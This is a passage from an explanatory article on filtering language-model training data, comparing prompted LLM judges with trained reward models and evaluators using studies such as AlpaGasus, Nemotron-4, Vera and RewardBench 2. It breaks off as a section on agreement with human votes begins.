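# Filtering Training Data by Quality: Prompted Large Language Models Compared with Trained Evaluators

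## How a model's quality judgements are used to filter training data

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large set of documents, mostly web pages. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions using smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. At either stage, developers can usually get more text than they need, but much of it is poor, such as pages of advertising and garbled menus, or machine-written answers that don't address the question. There is too much for people to read, so another model scores or ranks the candidates, and developers train only on those it rates highly.

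The selector is the model that scores the examples, and the student is the model that trains on the examples that are kept. Developers can use either a prompted judge or a trained evaluator as the selector. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions ("rate this answer from 1 to 10") and has not been trained for that task. A trained evaluator has learned from labelled examples to tell good text from bad.

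### From source to student

Every such pipeline has a source of candidates, a selector and a student. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its openly released chat models, the source was the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. It wrote several answers to each prompt, and a trained evaluator picked the best. The smaller models then trained on the chosen answers, which passed on some of the large model's ability. Practitioners call this rejection sampling. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the version with a trained evaluator as a common component of modern post-training.

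Choosing among generated responses is one of the two main uses of a selector, and it requires a quality judgement only when no simpler check will do. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers had the language model Kimi K3 work through tens of thousands of computer tasks and kept a run only if the result passed all of the task's unit tests (small programs that check whether the work does what it should). This left 40,820 runs for training a much smaller student model, Qwen3.5-9B, and no model had to judge their quality. Unit tests cannot check a letter of condolence or an explanation of compound interest, so choosing among responses like these requires a quality judgement.

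The other main use is choosing among web documents for pretraining. These documents already exist and have no prompt in common. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) scored the documents in a cleaned web crawl of 184 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and trained student models on between 10% and 80% of it.

The two uses can differ in scale by several orders of magnitude, which limits how much compute a selector can use per judgement. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the language model GLM-5.2 checked about 4,400 generated records of AI agents at work and passed 2,871 of them. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a trained evaluator with 4 billion parameters scored 322 million rows of web text. At any scale, the quality filter usually works alongside filters that need less compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the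 field, lists near-duplicate removal, format checks, and perplexity filtering, which discards text to which a reference model assigns a very low probability.

### How a prompted judge produces a score

The simplest method is to ask the model for a score. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. With some prompts, the model scores qualities such as accuracy and coherence separately before giving an overall score. Both approaches are called pointwise judging because the model judges one text at a time.

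In pairwise judging, the judge sees two texts and chooses the better one. Lambert (2025) reproduces a widely copied prompt in full in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It instructs the judge to compare two assistants' answers, give a brief explanation, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with a code for A, B or a tie. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models agree with people more closely when comparing texts than when scoring them. However, comparing every pair takes more calls than scoring each response. Four responses require six calls instead of four, and ten responses require 45 instead of ten.

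In a third method, the developer asks a language model a yes/no question about a passage and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the developer can look this one up. Sachdeva and colleagues used this method on web pages. They asked the model whether a passage would be informative for pretraining, and told it that an informative passage is well formatted, holds some usable knowledge of the world and contains nothing harmful. Two passages that would both have drawn a "yes" may still score, say, 0.93 and 0.71, so the developer can rank them. The method requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its written output.

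Finally, the developer can break quality into a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and others are looser principles, such as clear organisation. Developers often weight each criterion and add up the results to get a score. A stricter scheme rejects any example that fails a single criterion. *From Procedures to Permissions* used such a scheme, in which GLM-5.2 rejected a record if the agent's work was wrong or incomplete, the agent had opened a protected file, or the episode read unnaturally.

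### How developers make a trained evaluator

For generated responses, the usual trained evaluator is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers build it by adding a small layer that outputs this number to an existing language model. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled to show which response people (or sometimes another model) preferred. This need not take a vast amount of human labelling. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators sometimes rewrote the preferred response to improve it further, which produced a ranking of three responses instead of two.

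The labels say only which response won, so something has to connect a preference to a pair of numbers. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If response A has reward a and response B has reward b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, the probability P that A wins is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that A would win about 73 comparisons in 100. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of P for the response that won. The penalty is 0.31 if A is labelled as preferred and 1.31 if B is, in which case training pushes the two rewards towards the opposite order.

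Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the gap between them enters the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this is why a single reward can't be read as the probability that a response is good.

Filtering web documents usually requires a quality classifier that takes little enough compute to run over a whole corpus. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-language model, used a 24-billion-parameter language model to rate the educational value of a sample of pages on a scale of 0 to 5, then fitted a linear regression to predict those ratings from a numerical summary of each page. The regression scored the remaining pages and put 53% of the corpus in the range the paper treats as non-educational.

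Like a prompted judge, a fine-tuned judge gives its verdict in words or as a rating, but it has been trained further on examples of judging. Gu and colleagues describe the usual method, in which developers collect instructions, responses, and evaluations of those responses by people or a strong model such as GPT-4. They then choose a prompt format and train a smaller model to produce the evaluations, often with explanations. For *FineInstructions* (2026), researchers used an existing 3.8-billion-parameter judge of this type to rate question–answer pairs from 1 to 5, and kept those rated 4 or 5. For *IKS-Instruct* (2026), a dataset about Indian knowledge systems, the developers trained their own judge on 500 examples scored by experts. Critics are similar models that write out the faults of a response, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that developers can also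 use them to rank data.

Prompted language models and trained evaluators overlap as approaches, because many trained evaluators learned from labels that a prompted model supplied. These evaluators have largely learned to predict that model's judgements.

### Cut-offs and best-of-n selection

After scoring the candidates, a developer can either keep everything above a threshold or use best-of-n selection, which means drawing n responses to each prompt and keeping the one that ranks first. Lambert gives an example with four responses to each of five prompts, where a developer could keep the best response to each prompt or the five responses with the highest rewards overall. The second option amounts to a threshold of 0.7 in this case.

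| Prompt | Rewards of the four responses | Best-of-4 keeps | Cut-off of 0.7 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules keep five responses, but the cut-off keeps two for prompt 3 and none for prompt 5. This makes sense if a reward of 0.6 on prompt 5 means a worse response than 0.7 on prompt 3, but a reward model's training does not guarantee that. The model is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding 0.2 to every reward on prompt 5 would fit the recorded preferences equally well. The cut-off would then keep two responses to prompt 5, while best-of-4 would still pick the same one. A cut-off therefore needs scores that are comparable across prompts, whereas best-of-n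 needs only the right order within each prompt.

Developers do nevertheless use reward models with thresholds, and with some care the practice can work. The makers of *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a small fine-tuned judge, filtered four of their datasets with a reward model but gave each dataset its own threshold, which they found by trial training runs. Selection among web documents has no way round the problem, since no two pages answer the same prompt. There the common device is to set the cut-off relative to the corpus. *Edu-QuRating* kept pages that scored above the median on factual accuracy, on engagement and on pedagogical structure, and 16% of the rows cleared all three. (Had the three scores been unrelated, the figure would have been 12.5%.)

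Best-of-n always keeps something, even when all n responses are bad, so some pipelines combine it with a cut-off score. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), the selector scores each written chain of reasoning by how much it improves a model's prediction of the item a user chose next, compared with predicting without reasoning. It keeps the best chain for each case only if that chain's score is positive. Zero always means no improvement, so the same cut-off can be used for every case.

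The choice of rule also determines which test of a selector is informative. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined a prompted judge whose scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all responses. But when the judge was used to pick the best of four responses, it captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over random choice, in part because it gave many responses the same score.

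### Agreement, repeatability and benefit

People who call a selector reliable may have any of three properties in mind, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Agreement means that the selector's verdicts match a reference label, the verdict that the tester treats as correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests selectors on sets of four responses, exactly one of which is right, so guessing scores 25%. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) compares a rubric filter with human reviewers on the work of agents that write code for 3D scenes, and reports a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 91.1%. This means that the reviewers found defects in 87.2% of the runs that the filter rejected, and the filter caught 91.1% of the runs that the reviewers found defective. What agreement shows depends on who supplies the label. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, GLM-5.2 agreed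 with the stronger GPT-6 Sol on 91 of 100 records, which supports the choice of judge, but the two models could also agree because they miss the same problems.

Repeatability means that the selector gives the same verdict when the question is the same in substance, even if that verdict is wrong. Prompted judges are sometimes inconsistent. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the lower-scored one in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) to zero reduces variation between runs, but it cannot remove a contradiction between two ways of asking.

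A selector is beneficial if the student turns out better with it than without it. Only a training run can establish this, preferably one with a control. Lambert recommends training a second student on randomly chosen responses and concluding that the selector added no useful signal if the selected set does not do better. *3DCodeFactory* made a similar comparison. Its student's score on a benchmark of 3D tasks rose from 53.0 to 70.1 after training on filtered runs, and to 63.9 after training on a random sample of unfiltered runs. The filter clearly helped, though training on unfiltered runs was enough to produce nearly two thirds of the improvement.

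An evaluator that agrees with experts does not always select data that trains a better model. The evaluator behind *IKS-Instruct* correlated at 0.82 with expert scores on 100 new examples. Yet when the developers trained student models on three successive versions of the dataset, the most heavily curated version produced the weakest student, and a looser version with 13,882 examples produced the strongest. Stricter filtering leaves less data, and the strict version had only 7,130 examples, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having about half as much data.

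### The competing views

Some favour a trained evaluator. Nvidia's team began with a prompted judge for *Nemotron-4 340B* and switched to its reward model, which was more accurate on a standard test. Others think a strong prompted judge is enough, and Lambert thinks it generally unnecessary to train one's own unless the task involves substantial private information. Some use both. *Atla Selene Mini*, for example, added a prompted check to its reward-model filter. Sceptics doubt that finer quality scores matter much once the worst material has been removed. They can point to *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which a student model did about as well with a small classifier as with a far larger prompted model. The paper also suggests that quantity may eventually matter more than quality as the training set grows.

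## The case for a trained evaluator

A filter usually has to make one particular judgement, such as whether a statement about everyday life is plausible or which of two answers a customer would find more helpful. Supporters of trained evaluators argue that a model trained on thousands of labelled examples of that judgement will judge better than a general model given only a description in a prompt. The trained model can also be much smaller, and its scores are more finely graded than a verdict or a rating out of ten.

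### A small critic for GPT-3's output

The approach is older than the common use of prompted judges. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write millions of statements about everyday causes and effects to train a much smaller model. Each statement joins an event to an inference, as in "X starts running, so X gets in shape". After removing duplicates, they had about 6.5 million statements, at an estimated cost of $6,000. Raters accepted 78.5% of a sample, compared with 86.8% of an existing human-written collection, but that collection was a tenth of the size and had cost an estimated $40,000.

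To remove the bad statements, the researchers paid crowd workers to label 10,000 randomly chosen statements as correct or incorrect. They used 8,000 of the labels to train RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters (the largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion), and kept the rest for development and testing. The trained model, which they called a critic, scores how likely people are to accept a statement. By raising the cut-off score, the researchers could keep fewer statements of higher average quality.

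The student was GPT-2 XL, which is about 100 times smaller than GPT-3. The researchers trained it on three versions of the data, gave it new events, and asked people to rate the inferences it wrote.

| Filter | Statements kept | Share that raters accepted | Share of the student's inferences that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Mild | 5.1 million | 88.4% | not tested |
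| Moderate | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Strict | 3.0 million | 95.3% | not tested |
| Strictest | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

On the same test, raters accepted 73.3% of GPT-3's own inferences and 81.5% of those from a student trained on the human-written collection. The strictest filter therefore produced a student that did better than the model that wrote its training data. More data can't explain its gain over the student trained on unfiltered data, since the best student had the least data.

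However, these figures imply that the strictest cut-off reduced the number of acceptable statements from about 5.1 million to 2.4 million, discarding more than half of the good material to remove over 90% of the bad. West and colleagues could afford this because each statement had cost about a tenth of a cent.

The critic learned to detect more than clumsy wording. Some of the statements it rejected were odd in themselves ("PersonX has a fire in the bath"), but others combined two sensible halves that did not fit together, as when X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the acceptable statements first. The full critic, which was given both halves, scored 94.0%, compared with 86.2% for a version given only the event (the first half) and 79.3% for a random ranking. The critic did not keep only safe, repetitive statements,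 since the share of the collection that was distinct in wording rose from 68% to 80% under the strictest filter.

These conditions suited a trained evaluator. All the statements had the same form, and the people who labelled the critic's training data applied much the same standard as those who later rated the student. The comparison was between using the critic and using no filter, so it leaves open whether a prompted model could have filtered the data effectively.

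### Vera against larger models

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vera*, did compare a trained evaluator with prompted models. Vera has 5 billion parameters and scores the plausibility of a statement from 0 to 1. The researchers trained it on about 7 million correct and incorrect statements, which they derived automatically from 19 sets of questions and two databases of common knowledge. A four-option question, for example, becomes four statements, one of them correct. Part of the training extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to several. If the statements in a group have raw scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability that statement c is the correct one is

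P(c is correct) = e^(z_c) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the correct statement, which gives the model practice at telling a true statement from similar false ones. The model is also trained to classify each statement on its own, so that it can judge statements that come without alternatives.

The table gives accuracy on benchmarks whose training questions were not in Vera's training data. The prompted models answered yes or no when asked whether each statement was correct.

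| Model | Tasks similar to Vera's training | Tasks less similar |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | 77.4% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Vera came first in both columns, but the comparison is not quite fair to GPT-4 and ChatGPT. OpenAI's interface did not reveal their probabilities, so the researchers counted a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0, and broke ties between options with random noise. GPT-3.5's probabilities were available, and Vera led it by 10.6 points on the similar tasks and 4.5 on the others.

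As a filter, Vera had a narrower advantage. Liu and colleagues used it to rank machine-written statements that people had marked as true or false. It beat every alternative on two sets from sources it had trained on, but was only about as good as the best prompted models, including GPT-3.5, on a third set from an unfamiliar source. Filtering also helped a smaller model answer questions using background facts written by GPT-3. The unfiltered facts raised the model's accuracy from 60.5% to 67.4%, and removing those that Vera scored at 0.5 or below raised it to 70.7%. The smaller model read the facts while answering, and no student trained on them.

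### Nvidia's change of selector

Ranking whole responses to open-ended requests is harder than checking single sentences. Nvidia had to rank responses on a large scale for its chat model Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, because it generated over 98% of the model's post-training data. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, much of this data consisted of prompts, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. Nvidia used answer keys for maths problems that had them, and programs where they could check whether a response followed an instruction, but most prompts had no objective answer.

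For these prompts, Nvidia first used a prompted judge to compare each pair of responses twice, reversing their order the second time, and kept the pair only if the same response won both times. Nvidia later tried its own reward model and compared the two selectors on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. In the Chat-Hard category, where the two responses are difficult to tell apart, the reward model had an accuracy of 0.87, while the prompted judge had 0.54, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Nvidia considered this category especially important for ranking generated data and used the reward model from then on.

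At those rates, the reward model would put 13 of every 100 hard pairs in the wrong order, and the prompted judge would put 46. Asking the judge about each pair twice, once in each order, removes the pairs where it just follows the order of presentation, but not those where it makes the same mistake both times.

Nvidia trained the reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of 10,000 examples that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It trained the model to predict these five ratings instead of using the Bradley–Terry method, then combined the predictions in a weighted sum to get a single reward. Nvidia found that this made the model less likely to mistake length for helpfulness than a model trained on pairs, and better at grading small differences between similar responses.

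The 33-point gap overstates the reward model's advantage over the best prompted judges of 2024. Nvidia did not name the judge in this comparison, but its report also lists Chat-Hard scores for several well-known models, all above 54%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 80.6%, GPT-4o 70.4% and Claude 3 Opus 60.3%. The reward model still scored higher, at 87.1%. It also had 340 billion parameters, so its success supports training an evaluator but not using a small one.

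### RewardBench 2

Nvidia's reward model scored 92% on RewardBench as a whole, which left little room to measure further progress. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is much harder, and leading models score 20 or more points lower on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with four responses, only one of them right, so the task is the same as best-of-4 selection. The 25% baseline leaves more room between chance and a good selector than a test made of pairs. About 70% of the prompts are requests from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. There are six domains:

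- **Factuality:** the wrong responses contain errors of fact, some of them subtle ones that a model inserted on instruction.
- **Precise instruction following:** the right response obeys a rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u.
- **Mathematics:** the questions range from school geometry to university-level calculus and chemistry.
- **Safety:** the selector has to recognise when a model should comply with a request and when it should refuse.
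- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked.
- **Ties:** the question has several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. The selector should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the right ones.

The overall score is the plain average of the six. The table shows some of the leading entries, in per cent.

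| Selector | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (72B) | Fine-tuned judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
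| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |

The best entry is a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues classify LMUnit, along with Gemini and Claude, as a language model acting as a judge, but its developer, Contextual AI, trained it to evaluate text. If LMUnit is counted as a trained evaluator, the best prompted judge ranks fifth.

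Malik and colleagues scored prompted judges generously. They tested each judge in two ways and reported the better result. In one test, the judge picked the best of the four responses. In the other, it rated each response from 1 to 10 and got partial credit if the right response tied for first place.

About two thirds of the reward model's average lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from focus, where it is 18 points ahead. Over the other five domains, its average lead would be 2 points. In mathematics it is 12 points behind, probably because checking a solution means working through it. Gemini 2.5 Pro can do this in writing before it answers, while a reward model gives a score without writing out any reasoning. The ability of the underlying model also matters. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, one built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at maths, scored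 71.6% in this domain, while one built on a Llama model ten times larger scored 69.9%.

Language models helped supply the labels behind the factuality scores. GPT-4o marked each response as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of questions on which their labels conflicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% as a judge in this domain, even though this process might have favoured prompted judges, particularly the two labellers. GPT-4o scored 56.8%, according to results reproduced in *VERA* (2026), a paper on adapting judges that is unrelated to the Vera model. The same models apparently judged responses differently when told to find the best one than when told to check the facts.

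### Why training could help

In all of these comparisons, the trained and prompted selectors are different models, so some of the difference in results could come from the models rather than the training. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RM-OPD* by testing the same models before and after training. They prompted two 7-billion-parameter models to act as judges, then trained them on 74,000 pairs of responses about maths, code and safety. One model's average score on the maths and safety domains of RewardBench 2 rose from 45.3% to 74.7%, and the other's rose from 54.8% to 69.1%. These are small models, and a large one that already judges well would have less to gain.

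Labels probably help because they settle questions that a prompt leaves open. An instruction to prefer the more helpful answer does not specify how to weigh a small factual error against a clear explanation, or whether a long answer is better than a short one. Thousands of human choices contain that information, even if nobody could write it down as a rule. Training on comparisons also gives the model practice at the selector's task of picking the best of several similar texts.

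A second advantage of a trained evaluator is that its reward can take any value, so two responses seldom receive exactly the same score. Malik and colleagues found that prompted judges, by contrast, tended to give several of the four responses the same rating. Rewards also show how much better one response is than another, which a verdict that A is better than B does not. Nvidia's team noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the preferred ones and others far worse, and that a training method that ignored this taught the student to avoid good responses. They designed a new method in which the student learns a preference as strong as the gap between the two rewards.

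A developer can also adjust a trained evaluator so that its scores match real frequencies, which gives a cut-off a clear meaning. For example, roughly four in five of the statements scored at about 0.8 should then be true. Liu and colleagues found that Vera was overconfident and corrected this by dividing its raw scores by a constant. Afterwards, its scores differed from the actual share of correct statements by an average of no more than 3 percentage points on the benchmarks and 8 on the machine-written statements.

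The third advantage is that a trained evaluator can use less compute, which can be decisive when there are millions of candidates to filter. A reward model reads each response once and writes nothing. Malik and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model scores the more than 7,000 responses in RewardBench 2 in about eight minutes on Nvidia's H100 chips. The even smaller 4-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model averaged 75.5%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reward models save compute because of this design, not because they are trained. The judges that Su and colleagues trained write out their reasoning, which took about 4,400 tokens per verdict in the most accurate version.

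### Newer judges and familiar benchmarks

Much of this evidence involves GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges, which are far weaker than the models a developer could prompt today. A better general model might have closed the gap without special training.

The available 2026 scores on RewardBench 2 show little sign of this. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 on 100 prompts from the benchmark, 20 from each domain except ties, and GPT-6 got 75% right. On the same five domains of the full benchmark, the Skywork reward model averages 84.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.2%. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way, so GPT-6 may well be as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro or somewhat better, but its true score is unlikely to be far above the reward model's.

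Trained evaluators have also improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the Allen Institute for AI released the benchmark in June 2025, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025). In Malik and colleagues' table, six entries rank above Gemini 2.5 Flash, five of them trained evaluators.

Comparing scores between papers requires some care because their scoring rules differ. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts a tie for first place as an error, while Malik and colleagues give partial credit. The stricter rule lowers a prompted judge's score even though its verdicts are the same.

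Training does not guarantee a good evaluator. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists three trained judges of 4 to 8 billion parameters that average 51%, 54% and 61% on the five domains, while GPT-4o, with no training for the task, averages 62%.

The objection about training data is harder to answer. An evaluator may score well because the benchmark resembles its training examples, and a developer with different data would then see less benefit. Malik and colleagues suspected a similar problem with the first RewardBench, where outside developers' models did better than expected from their RewardBench 2 scores.

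Their own experiments show how much the choice of data matters. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets: an earlier Skywork collection of 80,000 comparisons, which its developers had assembled to produce high scores on existing benchmarks, and a set of 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Training on the Skywork data gave an accuracy of 92.3% on focus and 62.5% on factuality, while training on the GPT-4o data gave 76.2% and 75.4%. Focus is the domain in which the newer Skywork model has its largest lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Factuality is the domain that GPT-4o helped to label, so GPT-4o influenced both the training data and the test. In both domains, changing the data had a larger effect than the difference between the best reward model and the best prompted judge.

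An evaluator's training in one area may also fail to carry over to another. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, the model that gained 29 points on maths and safety rose only from 59.4% to 61.0% on a different benchmark, which tested ordinary chat. In an earlier experiment with simpler training, adding maths examples lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. *VERA* reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge fell from 81.4% to 50.4% on the safety domain of RewardBench 2 after further training on general judgements and preferences, with no examples aimed at safety. On some tests of agreement with human preferences, prompted judges also outperform reward models.

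This narrowness does less harm in filtering than on a general benchmark, because a developer usually knows what the candidates will look like. West and colleagues took their 10,000 labels from a random sample of the statements they were about to filter, so the critic judged only the type of text it had learned from. Liu and colleagues later tested the same critic on a wider range of commonsense questions, where it scored between 37% and 43%, far below GPT-3.5. A public reward model may also do poorly on an unfamiliar type of text, and a developer would need to label a fresh sample of that text to find out.

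## The case for a prompted large model

A developer who has to label a fresh sample for every new type of text may skip the labeling and then not notice that the trained evaluator is failing. Advocates of prompted judges therefore consider a capable general model safer. It has been trained on almost every type of text, so it should make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar candidates, and a developer can change its criteria by rewriting a few lines of instructions.

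### AlpaGasus

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AlpaGasus* that filtering data with a prompted model can take little work. They started with the 52,002 examples that Stanford researchers had used to train Alpaca from Meta's LLaMA. Each example had an instruction, any accompanying input, and a response written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Many of the responses were wrong or irrelevant.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each example's response from 0 to 5. They had it write the score on the first line and an explanation below, so the explanation could not influence the score. After looking at the distribution of scores, they kept everything rated 4.5 or higher, which left 9,229 examples, or 18% of the data. They did not label any examples by hand or train a selector.

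They then trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, using Alpaca's training settings, and compared them with Alpaca models of the same sizes on 730 instructions from four test sets. GPT-4 rated each pair of responses twice, in both orders. The models trained on the filtered data did better than Alpaca on all four sets. They also did better than models trained on 9,000 examples chosen at random, so the gain did not come from using less data. A looser cut-off of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and produced a model about as good as Alpaca.

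ChatGPT chose the data and GPT-4 judged the results, so a bias shared by the two OpenAI models could have inflated the gain. Chen and colleagues therefore asked three people to compare the 13-billion-parameter students on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the student trained on filtered data won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64. This supports GPT-4's judgement, but tests with fixed answers showed much less benefit. Students trained on filtered data led by less than a point on three benchmarks and trailed by about two points on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. A later baseline that kept only the longest responses also cast doubt on how much ChatGPT's judgement had contributed.

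As a side effect, the filter kept only 85 of the 718 coding examples (12%), and the smaller student showed no advantage over Alpaca at coding. A judge that rates examples one at a time cannot keep subjects in balance, so the developer has to do that separately.

The method did transfer easily to another dataset and another grading model, and neither change required new labels. With the same cut-off, the researchers reduced a set of 15,000 human-written examples to 2,996, and the resulting student beat one trained on the full set. When they replaced ChatGPT with Claude 2, the student trained on about 8,000 selected examples beat Alpaca on three of the four test sets.

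### Fine-tuned judges on unfamiliar tests

AlpaGasus did not compare ChatGPT with a trained evaluator. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with four fine-tuned judges that anyone could download. JudgeLM and PandaLM choose between two answers, Prometheus rates one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both. Each judge's developers had tested it on data similar to its training data, and Huang and colleagues tested the judges on other data as well.

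The table gives accuracy for every test except Prometheus's own, which measures the correlation between its ratings and the reference labels. MT-Bench contains multi-turn conversations. LLMBar contains pairs of answers, only one of which follows the instruction. In its adversarial sets, the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent.

| Judge | Its own test | GPT-4 on that test | MT-Bench | LLMBar, natural pairs | LLMBar, average of four adversarial sets |
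|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4% | 84.2% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| PandaLM (7B) | 69.0% | 75.8% | 55.2% | 59.0% | 26.7% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 53.6% | 56.9% | 51.7% | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| Prometheus (13B; 7B on LLMBar) | 0.864 | 0.742 | 53.2% | 53.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 66.9% | 93.5% | 73.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuned judges can surpass GPT-4 on tests similar to their training data, but only Prometheus clearly did. JudgeLM beat GPT-4 by 0.14 points on F1 score but trailed it on accuracy. GPT-4 led by a wide margin on tests unlike that data.

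The adversarial results are the most worrying for filtering. On every adversarial set, every fine-tuned judge scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The judges consistently favored polished answers that failed to follow the instruction. If many of the candidates were answers of this kind, a developer would do better to choose at random.

Trained evaluators can also do poorly when the form of the question changes. Prometheus was trained to rate single answers, and when asked to choose between two on JudgeLM's test, it was right 24.6% of the time. Having it rate each answer separately and comparing the ratings raised this to 54.2%, still far below JudgeLM and GPT-4.

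Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned general language models into task-specific classifiers. In their view, the models had learned to map one type of input to one set of labels and had lost much of their ability to follow new instructions. To test this, they trained three judges on the same data. The first wrote its verdict in words, as a language model normally does. The second used the same underlying model with a new output layer that gave only a class or a score. The third was a classifier built on DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller.

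The three judges scored almost the same on JudgeLM's test, at 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, although the first should have done best if they were drawing on the general abilities of a large language model. On Prometheus's test, their ratings correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. The training data therefore seems to have determined the verdicts much more than the model did. However, DeBERTa fell well behind on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the examples were too long for it to process in full.

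These judges had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on one dataset, so some of GPT-4's advantage probably comes from its size and general ability. The best trained evaluators have since improved greatly. The results are strong evidence against using a small judge on data unlike its training data, but weaker evidence against training a judge in general.

### Agreement with human votes

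*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for reward models. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The accuracy figures leave out ties.

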